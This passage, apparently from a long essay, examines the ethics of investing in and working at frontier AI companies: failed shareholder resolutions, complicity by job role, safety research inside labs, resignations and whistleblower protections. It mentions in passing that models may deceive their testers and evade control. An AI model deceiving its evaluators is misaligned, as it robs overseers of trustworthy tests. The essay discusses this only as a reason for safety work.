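| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | 3.7% | Glass Lewis |
| Amazon, 2026 | A report on what AI and data centres do to its emissions targets | 18.4% | Glass Lewis |
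| Meta, 2026 | A report on risks from the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% | Glass Lewis |
| IBM, 2026 | A resolution on AI | 2.4% | Boardroom Alpha |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on oversight of the data used in AI | 13.4% | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on its human rights checks | 26.3% | Microsoft |
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on data operations in human rights hotspots | 27.5% | Microsoft |

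None of the resolutions passed. Those that Glass Lewis describes deal with matters such as emissions, discrimination, deepfakes and data. None is a request for a company to slow down or to explain how it would keep control of its models, so these votes are weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to such a request.

The resolutions on AI data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. Its reasons, in *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025), include copyright lawsuits, Microsoft's record on customer data and its relationship with OpenAI. Investors who cannot buy shares in OpenAI, because it is private, can still question Microsoft about it.

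Part of the fall in support reflects a wider trend. Fenwick's *2025 Proxy Results* (2025) reports that average support for shareholder proposals at Silicon Valley's 150 largest public companies fell from 20.4 to 18 per cent in a year. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) finds that environmental and social proposals won much less support than those on how a company governs itself. But support for AI resolutions fell far faster than 2.4 points a year.

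Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless the resolution identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution. The Microsoft results are consistent with that. The two human rights resolutions followed a summer of criticism over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, as GeekWire notes, so shareholders had a definite case to consider. But Microsoft had cut off some of the services before the vote, after journalists exposed their use, so the press seems to have had more effect than the shareholders.

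Microsoft shareholders are due to vote again on the human rights resolution on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors want the company to assess whether customers such as armed forces misuse its AI and cloud services. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) says the sponsors now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million a year earlier. *Microsoft Aktie* (2026), a German preview of the meeting, reports that the board opposes all four shareholder resolutions, including this one.

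### Founders' votes, private owners and the SEC

Founders hold 60.8 per cent of the votes at Meta and 52.9 per cent at Alphabet. They own less than a fifth of either company's economic value, but their special shares carry ten votes each. In 2026 other shareholders proposed resolutions to give every share one vote, which won 26.5 per cent support at Meta and 31.2 per cent at Alphabet. Most of the outside shareholders were in favour, according to Glass Lewis, but the founders could defeat the resolutions with their extra votes.

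Founders' votes don't explain the failure of AI resolutions, however. At Meta, most of the other shareholders did not support them either. The blog post *Meta AGM Results* recalculates the company's results without Mark Zuckerberg's shares. Support for giving all shares equal votes rises to 85.2 per cent, but support for the AI data resolution rises only from 10.2 to 32.9 per cent, and for one on data protection and AI chatbots from 6.6 to 21.3 per cent.

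Outsiders have even less say at the laboratories themselves. They cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, and OpenAI is still private, so it holds no annual meeting where a member of the public could propose a resolution. OpenAI's large investors can negotiate with it, but mostly out of public view.

Shareholders also have less access to the ballot than they did. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, used to advise companies that asked whether they could leave a resolution out, but in November 2025 it announced that it would stop reviewing most of these requests. Amazon tried to exclude twelve resolutions in 2025, and the SEC's staff agreed with it on only five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote. McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues (2026) report in *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* that 334 resolutions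 went to a vote across the market in the season that ended in June 2026, down from 627 two seasons earlier. In *The 2026 Proxy Season*, Zepralka, Perry and Walsh (2026) warn against predicting future trends from such an unusual year.

The SEC now wants to end federal oversight of these votes. Holloway (2026), in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, reports that Microsoft has agreed to keep its shareholders' rights through that year regardless. The existing federal rule lets a company exclude a resolution that repeats one from recent years if the earlier one won less than 5 per cent on its first vote, 15 per cent on its second or 25 per cent on its third. The AI data resolution at Meta won 9.9 per cent in 2025 and 10.2 per cent in 2026, so Meta could probably exclude it in 2027.

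Shareholders can still vote against directors, because companies cannot keep board elections off the ballot. Peggy Alford, who chairs the Meta committee responsible for pay and governance, won 86.4 per cent of the vote in 2026, but only 56.3 per cent excluding Zuckerberg's shares. The shareholders who opposed her may have had reasons unrelated to AI. At a company without a controlling founder, such as Microsoft or Amazon, a director with that little support might lose her seat the following year.

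### When staying becomes an excuse

An investor can always say that she keeps her shares to influence the company. Sometimes this is true, but sometimes she would have kept them anyway because their price was rising. Like Gardner's arms dealer, she can use this defence only if it is her real reason, which means she would sell once she had no influence left.

An investor's conduct is better evidence of her intentions than her statements are. A fund manager who says he keeps his shares to press for safety, but has never asked a company about it, is not pressing for it. A manager who votes against every AI resolution may have good reasons, since some are badly drafted, but he should be able to say what he asked for instead.

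Engagement is less likely to become an excuse if the investor sets its terms before she starts:

- She makes a demand that an outsider could check. "Take safety seriously" is too vague, but a cloud company either does or does not require the laboratories it supplies to share their test results.
- She sets a deadline. Since successful engagements took a year and a half on average in Dimson, Karakaş and Li's study, two annual meetings would be a fair limit for an ordinary request. A laboratory about to release a dangerous model calls for a much shorter one.
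- She says what she will do if the company refuses, such as voting against the directors and then selling.

Deadlines matter because an investor's chance of success falls each time a company's board refuses. A board that has refused twice will probably refuse again. If each attempt instead had an independent 18 per cent chance of success, an investor would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, and it would make sense to keep trying.

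Selling barely affects a company's cost of capital, but Anat Admati and Paul Pfleiderer have argued that the threat to sell can still put pressure on managers when it comes from a large shareholder who knows more than the market does. They reason that other investors will take her sale as bad news, which managers whose pay depends on the share price will want to avoid. A venture fund with a board seat might be in that position, but an ordinary saver is not. The threat is mainly useful to her as a way to hold herself to a deadline, because she can't quietly extend one that she has told other people about.

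An index-fund manager cannot threaten to sell one company's shares, but it can threaten to vote against directors, and it can offer its clients a fund that follows a different index. If it does neither after years of unanswered requests, it can no longer claim to be staying to press for change.

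## Does an AI company employee's responsibility depend on the job?

Investors supply a frontier developer with money, and employees do its work. Some of that work goes straight into the models, and some would be much the same at a law firm. Four people at one developer cover most of the range:

- A capability researcher makes each model able to do more than the last, for instance by planning larger training runs.
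- A safety researcher tests whether models deceive people and looks for ways to keep them under control.
- A product engineer turns finished models into things customers will pay for, such as a tool for answering complaints.
- A cook makes lunch in the office.

Suppose, as before, that the developer exposes people to an unjustified risk.

### Four jobs compared

Kutz would count both researchers and the engineer as participants, because each intends to help build or sell models. The cook is a harder case. Miriam could not say that she only worked in the lab, because her research made no sense outside the larger project, but a cook's work would make sense in any workplace. If the cook works for a catering firm, she resembles the grocer who sold cheese for the picnic. If the developer employs her directly, she looks more like the land-mine company's shipping clerk, whom Kutz counts as a participant.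 It would be strange if her complicity depended on which company employed her.

In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the career advice charity 80,000 Hours says that capability researchers, who train larger models on more data, probably do the most to speed up AI. Building applications does less, though good products attract investment that pays for the next model. The charity thinks the great majority of jobs at these companies, including those in sales and operations, mainly help the company succeed and so speed up AI.

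The cook's contribution is still tiny. Ivan Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic in 2022 and 2023, recalls that the company brought in a sushi chef one evening. According to NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months*, a co-founder wrote the next day that he would rather they served rice and beans. Anthropic would presumably have trained the same models whichever meal it served.

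The safety researcher probably knows most about the danger, because studying it is her job. But the product engineer can hardly claim not to know about it. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after the breach of Hugging Face, employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that the industry was moving too fast. When Coxon resigned, an Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." The cook may overhear such talk, but she can't judge whether it is right, and she has no more say over the models than Drosihn had over the sale of the gas.

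An employee's job title is weak evidence of their purpose. A capability researcher may be willing to wait for safety tests that a product engineer sees as a nuisance before a launch.

| | Participation | Contribution | Knowledge | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability researcher | Clear | The largest | What the next model may be able to do | More capable models |
| Safety researcher | Clear | Lowers the risk, but may speed up AI | The most about the danger | Safer models |
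| Product engineer | Clear | Revenue for later models | Faults that customers report, and office talk | Sales |
| Cook | Doubtful | Almost none | Office talk | Lunch |

Theories of complicity disagree most about the safety researcher. On Kutz's account, she participates as fully as the capability researcher does. Lepora and Goodin would say that her knowledge makes her more responsible for what she contributes, but that she doesn't share the wrongful purpose. Under the Catholic doctrine, the verdict depends on her tasks. A grave reason could justify testing a finished model, but only duress could excuse her for training the model to behave well.

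### The case for safety research inside a laboratory

A safety researcher's main defence is that her work reduces the danger. The charity 80,000 Hours considers some safety, security and policy jobs at AI companies among the most useful that a suitable person can do, even when the company is making things more dangerous overall. Researchers at these companies can study models that outsiders haven't seen, and they have more computing power. Few people have the skills for these jobs. The charity also guesses that preventing the theft of powerful models is useful however irresponsible the company is.

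A safety researcher can also influence her colleagues. A capability researcher may take the danger more seriously if he eats lunch every day with someone who studies it. 80,000 Hours thinks staff can become part of a company's conscience but advises against taking a job mainly for that reason. Its more recent *What should you do next?* tells people already at frontier companies that they have rare influence, which may soon disappear. It says that OpenAI made meaningful commitments after employees raised concerns about the company's political activities. The safety researcher may also be the first to see a danger that the public should know about, though reporting it brings its own difficulties.

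The charity is not entirely independent. It discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Even so, it recommends avoiding most jobs at these companies unless one has great trust in their leaders. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explains that the charity revised its advice because events since 2023 had made it more concerned about such work.

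### The case against

*Several promising software engineers have asked me* advises software engineers against working at a frontier laboratory, even on safety research. It mainly argues that most safety work at laboratories does not solve the hard problems and "enables or excuses" the building of ever larger models.

The best example of enabling is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models do what people want, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Tests for dangerous abilities can have a similar effect, because a developer can use the scores as targets for improvement.

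A defender could reply that brake makers deserve no blame for making cars easier to sell. The comparison holds if the developer would release the model anyway, because the safety researcher then makes the release less dangerous. If nobody would buy the model without her work, she is part of the reason for its release. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or ignores instructions, so research on those faults is worth a lot to the company. Research on deception probably adds less to sales, because customers can't see whether a model would deceive its testers.

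Speeding up AI matters because it leaves less time to prepare. Suppose that a future model carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and that the safety researcher's work lowers this to 9.9 per cent. Her work also helps the company grow, which brings the model forward. If each month of preparation would have lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points, she does more good than harm only if she brings the model forward by less than:

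0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 months

The figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Extra time also isn't always useful. 80,000 Hours says that if chips keep accumulating while research slows, progress could later come in a sudden and more dangerous jump. The charity guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk overall, but acknowledges strong disagreement about which research does so.

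The charge that safety work excuses the company is also about its reputation. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* claims that looking serious about safety helps laboratories recruit idealistic capability researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. There is some evidence for the claim about recruitment. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety seemed to have attracted some top engineers. Coxon joined mainly because of that reputation, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), and he worked on pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model its basic knowledge. So the reputation of Anthropic's safety staff may have helped the company hire someone who made its models more capable.

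A safety researcher can lend her employer less credibility by being frank in public. Evan Hubinger did this while still working at Anthropic. Antonin quotes him as writing that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Such frankness gives people a reason not to assume that the problem is under control, which is the false impression critics worry about most. Cynics might say that it also makes Anthropic look even more trustworthy.

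On Pauer-Studer's account, a safety researcher's responsibility depends on whether the company lets her do the job she claims to do. OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI. In 2024 several senior members left, reportedly in part because the team had not received the computing power, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. A researcher there could no longer defend herself by citing the promise. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in 2026, was proud of his work there, but he wrote in a letter quoted by Global News that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

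The strength of the charge against safety research therefore depends on the work, which may differ between people with the same job title. The charge is strong when the work mostly improves products or publicity, and weak when the work can delay a release and addresses dangers that customers never see.

### Joining a careful company

Capability researchers and even product engineers sometimes claim that they also reduce the risk. They argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than a careless one, and that their work keeps the careful one there. If this is true, training better models at a careful company may make everyone safer.

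Some evidence supports the argument. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its development of more capable models to stronger safety measures. 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which produced similar policies within a year. A company with weak models would probably have had less influence.

The argument for joining the most careful laboratory cannot be right at every laboratory. If the staff of each one believe theirs is the most careful, they all have a reason to race, and most of them are mistaken. Someone who joins for this reason also needs to show that her work helps the careful company more than it speeds up the whole industry, because rivals learn from a better model and may hurry to match it.

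Shaya Zarkesh accepted the argument when he joined Anthropic in 2024, and he later led a team that maintained its research infrastructure. He left in 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In Zarkesh (2026), *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. He thinks people who believe in their own good intentions find it easier to compromise on safety to stay ahead. According to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火*, a Chinese summary of the letter, Zarkesh also thinks this belief makes staff too quick to suspect that rivals' safety measures are competitive tactics.

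In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its central promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Fortune (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued. He may be right, but if falling behind is always worse than continuing, nothing the company learned about a model's dangers could give it a reason to stop, and its carefulness would make little difference when it was most needed.

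In Anthropic's favour, Amodei announced several measures on 2 December 2026 to slow the development of the company's next model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. Zarkesh himself credits the company with delaying that model's training and admitting outside evaluators. He doubts that this will be enough, because Anthropic has alienated the rivals it hopes will follow its example.

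Someone deciding whether to join should therefore look at what a company has given up for safety, such as months of delay or a lucrative contract, and at whether its rivals then did the same. The defence fails if the company abandons its promises whenever keeping them would mean losing time or money, or if each of its advances makes its rivals go faster. So far the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. Most of its staff joined because they believed in the company, so they are not the best people to ask. Vendrov felt early on that he and his colleagues were not doing what mattered, but he found their arguments so persuasive that he could never win. People who resign are also a biased sample.

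### Shares, rank and dependence

Two people with the same job can bear different amounts of responsibility. AI laboratories pay many of their staff partly in shares, which they usually earn by staying for a set period. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before they own any shares. Coxon left after four months and received none, though he still had shares in OpenAI.

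By June 2026, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*. In one sale in October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of nearly $11 million each. Parameter reports that about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each.

An employee who accepts shares instead of a higher salary leaves the company with more cash, so she helps to finance it as well as working for it. Like a supplier that owns part of a laboratory, she also gains if it wins the AI race, which gives her a reason not to examine the risk too closely. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic's lonely island*, 2026) to about $1.5 trillion at its listing in November. Shares that an employee already held gained roughly 50 per cent in six months. If a safety researcher owns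 $1 million of shares and her report delays a model, she loses $100,000 if the share price falls 10 per cent.

Employees who say they never think about their shares when they argue for costly safety measures may be sincere, but people are poor judges of their own biases. Some have promised to give much of the money to charity, but they still want the share price to rise, and may feel better about wanting it. Owning shares can, however, make an employee's warning more convincing to colleagues, because when she calls for a delay she is asking them to accept a loss that she will share. On balance, it seems wiser to pay people in cash if they decide whether a model is safe.

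Senior staff usually bear more responsibility than juniors in the same job, because they have more influence and know more. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* predicts that laboratories will reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers as the stakes rise. A junior researcher may then not know that a test went badly, which would excuse her for saying nothing but would not excuse a manager who had read the result.

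Employees who depend on the job are less to blame for staying. Someone on an American work visa who loses her job usually has about 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, and a cook with children may not be able to afford a month without wages. Both have more choice than the bank teller at gunpoint, but it would be harsh to judge them as if leaving were easy. A well-known capability researcher who could have a new job within a week doesn't have that excuse. Neither does an employee who has already sold $30 million of shares, though 80,000 Hours warns that high pay keeps some people in jobs they think they should leave.

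### The call to stigmatise AI workers

Some opponents of the industry think people should treat work on frontier AI as shameful. They argue that anyone who really believes the developers are endangering every child on Earth should be willing to condemn the people doing it, and that complaining only about "race dynamics" makes the danger sound unreal. They say critics can make an engineer's job less prestigious even though they cannot take away the salary. A few would also stigmatize safety researchers, whom they accuse of helping the companies deflect criticism, but would stop stigmatizing anyone who leaves and speaks out.

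Social pressure could work to some extent. Many researchers have a choice of well-paid jobs, so the opinions of friends and former teachers may affect which one they take. Campaigners used similar methods against the tobacco industry.

One reply is that the campaign misjudges people's motives. Someone can do something seriously wrong without being wicked, and many employees joined because they were afraid of AI and wanted to help. Even Zarkesh, who thinks Anthropic may be making the world worse, believes it tends to hire altruistic people. Opponents can rightly answer that good motives don't make the work harmless, but that supports criticising the work rather than calling the workers evil.

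Stigma may also be counterproductive. People who are compared to Nazis tend to stop listening, and some employees have said so. Shame most affects the people who care most about doing right. If it drives out worried safety researchers and leaves colleagues who don't take the danger seriously, the laboratory becomes more reckless, much as the Nigerian railway got worse when its most demanding customers left. This objection is weaker when stigma discourages people from joining, provided it discourages capability researchers at least as much as safety researchers.

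Coxon's resignation suggests a better approach. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, but he told a newspaper that Anthropic's safety work was sincere. The Irish Times reports that some AI workers afterwards urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. They might have been less receptive to a stranger who called them murderers.

A stigma on everyone who works for an AI company would also fall on its cooks, who have done almost nothing to deserve it. Harsh criticism is easier to justify when it is about a particular person's conduct. If a senior researcher who works on making AI more capable thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that his work will help to kill everyone, and he does it mainly for the money, his friends are entitled to tell him that he is doing something terrible.

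## Can an employee end complicity by leaving, objecting or whistleblowing?

An engineer who concludes that his laboratory is taking unjustified risks can try to stop contributing, make up for his past contributions, or prevent the harm, but one act rarely does all three. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he felt he "can't be part of this anymore", and at first he meant only to leave, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Leaving silently would have ended his part in the work but changed little else. He also published a warning to try to influence what the companies did next.

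### Leaving, objecting and making amends

An employee who resigns stops contributing, but the laboratory keeps the work he has already done. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has to remove his work from its models because he left. Where an engineer goes next also matters. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* notes that Coxon had previously quit OpenAI. If neither company was acting responsibly, as he later said, his first departure only moved his contribution from OpenAI to Anthropic. An engineer can also add to a model before he leaves, for instance by spending his last month training his replacement.

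Making up for past work takes something more. An employee could correct reassurances he once gave the public, give away what he earned from his shares, or do safety research elsewhere. If the danger he helped create hasn't yet hurt anyone, the best amends are probably to help reduce it, so making amends and preventing harm often call for the same acts.

Objecting from inside may prevent harm, because managers listen to people they need. But an engineer who objects and continues to train models is still contributing.

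| Course | Ends his contribution? | Makes up for past work? | Prevents the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigning quietly | Yes, except for work already in use | No | Hardly, if the laboratory replaces him |
| Resigning and speaking out | Yes, with the same exception | Partly | Only if others act on the warning |
| Objecting and staying | No | Only if managers change course | Sometimes |
| Moving to harmless work inside the company | Mostly | No | Only if he uses his position to object |
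| Whistleblowing | Not by itself | Partly | Only if someone with power acts |

### De George's conditions

Whistleblowing, on the definition in *Examining Whistleblowing Intention*, is the disclosure by present or former members of an organisation of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the standard test of when it is justified. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes it as a "rule of thumb" for engineers and other employees of large corporations. They may go public about the safety of a product if:

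1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. they have told their superiors about their concerns; and
3. having got no satisfaction, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a duty only if the engineer also has:

4. documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and the company's policy is wrong; and
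5. strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent the harm.

Complaining internally first gives the company a chance to fix the problem, or to show the engineer that he is mistaken. According to EBSCO, experts generally allow exceptions when somebody is in immediate danger or when a warning would let the employer hide the evidence.

The stricter conditions for a duty make sense because of what whistleblowers risk. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that employers demote, bully and fire them, and that some whistleblowers go to prison. One might therefore think whistleblowing goes beyond what duty requires. It would be harsh to demand that someone wreck their career for a disclosure that changes nothing.

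### Davis's complicity theory

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory does not fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, names his three objections the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure:

- **Burden.** A duty to save strangers from harm normally applies when saving them is cheap, as when a passer-by can throw a rope to a drowning man. Whistleblowing is often very expensive, so a theory that rests on such a duty should not require it.
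- **Missing harm.** Many whistleblowers reveal a fraud or a cover-up that threatens nobody's safety, or reveal a danger too late to avert it.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom stop the wrong, and hardly any have strong evidence beforehand that they will. If they needed it, almost nobody would ever have a duty to speak.

Davis tests his theory on the case of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. In January 1986 Boisjoly argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke up the next day, killing all seven people on board. He then told a presidential commission what had happened. If he had instead helped his employer mislead the commission, he would have become a party to the deception. Preventing the crew's deaths could not have been the reason for his duty to testify, because they had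 already died.

On Davis's theory, an employee must therefore reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone who represents it, when:

1. what she would reveal comes from her work for the organisation;
2. she belongs to it voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not reveal it;
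5. she is justified in believing both of these things; and
6. both of them are true.

Davis drops the requirement that disclosure prevent harm, because a person can stop being a party to a wrong even if it continues. He also drops the requirement for documented proof, although the whistleblower still needs good grounds for her beliefs. His theory makes her burden easier to accept, because people must sacrifice more to avoid doing wrong themselves than to rescue strangers. A delivery driver must stop for a child in the road even if he loses his job over the delay, but he need not give up his job to protect a child from somebody else's driving.

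An obvious objection to Davis's account is that an employee could avoid complicity by resigning quietly. A defender of Davis could answer that the employee's past work goes on contributing after she has left, which is certainly true of code in an AI model. But CIO Wiki points out that Davis's account applies only to people still inside the organisation. That is odd if past work counts, because a former engineer's work may be just as useful to the laboratory as a present engineer's.

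Kline thinks that the supposed paradoxes rest on misunderstandings of the standard theory and its model cases. He also argues that Davis cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though disclosures can damage a company's reputation and cause its staff to lose their jobs. This is a good point, since governments don't pass whistleblower laws to help employees avoid complicity. But society's reasons for wanting disclosures don't explain why an individual is obliged to make one.

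### What is there to disclose?

Suppose the engineer thinks training the next model is too dangerous, although it breaks no law and his managers have hidden nothing. On De George's test, he may go public once he has complained all the way up to the board, if a serious chance of catastrophe counts as serious harm. He has no duty to go public, because he is unlikely to have documents that would convince an impartial observer while experts disagree about the danger, and he has little reason to expect that publicity would stop the training.

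Davis's theory is more demanding, because it does not require the engineer to expect success and it counts lawful conduct as wrongdoing if it is seriously immoral. If the training is wrong and the engineer is justified in believing so, he must reveal what he has learned from his work. But the general danger is already publicly known. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger confirmed Coxon's warning in public. An engineer who repeated the warning to a newspaper would be protesting rather than disclosing anything.

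Coxon's warning was mostly protest. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what the pressure to win might lead to. His only disclosure that outsiders could not easily have known was that executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than in the press. That is relevant to whether the public can trust their reassurances, but difficult to document.

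Lawful training can still produce facts worth disclosing. A laboratory might skip a test that it promised to run, or tell the public that a risk is small when its internal estimate is large. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the Hugging Face tests. An engineer who knew this beforehand could have reported a fact that a regulator could check. The engineer would also have come much closer to meeting De George's conditions for a duty to blow the whistle, because getting one company to change its tests is far easier than ending an AI race.

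Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, suggests another basis for disclosure: leaking state secrets can be justified if the leaker shows restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and deliberate about. A laboratory's private estimate of the chance of catastrophe might qualify even if nobody there had done wrong. A company normally has more right than a government to keep its affairs private, but that right is weaker if its secrets concern a danger to everyone. Some secrets still should not be published. For example, an engineer who is worried about instructions for making a model write a dangerous computer virus should go to a regulator, because publishing them would endanger people.

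### Exit agreements, letters and a resignation

The clearest success so far concerned contracts rather than models. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down in response to media coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. Anybody could read the agreement and see what was wrong with it, and OpenAI could fix it without delaying a model.

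In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish those who go public after other channels fail. California has since required large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, and Congress is considering a whistleblower bill. The letter probably helped, but other people were campaigning for the same things.

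The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 had more than 1,100 signatories at launch. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the Hugging Face breach, which became public the same month. Amodei's September essay repeated the phrase, but this is weak evidence that the letter changed what the laboratories do, because repeating a phrase is much easier for a chief executive than delaying a model.

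Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026, and his posts drew more than 125 million views. Amodei's essay appeared in the same week. A week after the resignation, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). On 16 September Senator John Kennedy tried to fast-track a bill that would require an emergency off-switch in advanced models, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it, objecting that such a broad rule might affect search engines and medical software (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Coxon's resignation led to no immediate legislation, and the summer's hacking incidents had already alarmed many of the same people.

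### What the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal protections for private-sector workers are mostly tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only people who report a breach of the law. New York's law is broader. Three measures matter most for frontier developers:

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Whom it protects | What they can report |
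|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | In force, and applies to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | Breaches of EU law |
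| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not yet passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53 because it protects warnings about a danger only if the danger could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Extinction is far above that threshold, so an engineer who fears it is more likely to be excluded because of his job. SB 53 probably protects a safety researcher who tests models, but probably not an engineer who only trains them. It also covers reports to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

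The EU directive concerns reports of breaches of Union law, as the Regional Anti-Corruption Initiative's *Breaking the Silence* (2021) notes. It therefore does not cover conduct that is dangerous but lawful. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which makes some reckless conduct unlawful in Europe. Since November 2025, people who work with AI developers have been able to report suspected breaches anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office. An engineer employed in San Francisco could presumably report breaches too, but he might find it hard to rely on European law if his employer then fired him.

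The federal bill would give the most protection to an employee who worries about training that is lawful. It would cover him if he reasonably believes that there is a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. American law already uses this standard for government employees, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. But courts consider how likely the harm is and how soon it may come, as a federal appeals court did in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). A warning that next week's test has no working safeguards would have a good chance of meeting the standard, but a court could find the danger too unlikely and too distant if the warning is that AI may kill everyone within a decade.

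Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that he tried to fast-track it in late September 2026 and that it was still pending on 5 November. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither version passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections in the next one.

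Congress could also weaken SB 53. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a separate proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a version now in preparation would override only less strict state laws.

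Anthropic's stock market listing may have protected its staff more than any of these AI laws has. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic misled investors about its safety tests, an engineer of any rank could report that under the Act. OpenAI is still private, so its staff have less protection of this kind.

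### What happens to people who speak up

Martin's *Whistleblowing* draws on his years of advising whistleblowers in Australia, whose stories were remarkably similar. They typically spoke out about a problem at work, suffered reprisals, and got no useful help from the official bodies they turned to. People whose complaints went smoothly had less reason to call him, so his experience probably makes retaliation look more common than it is.

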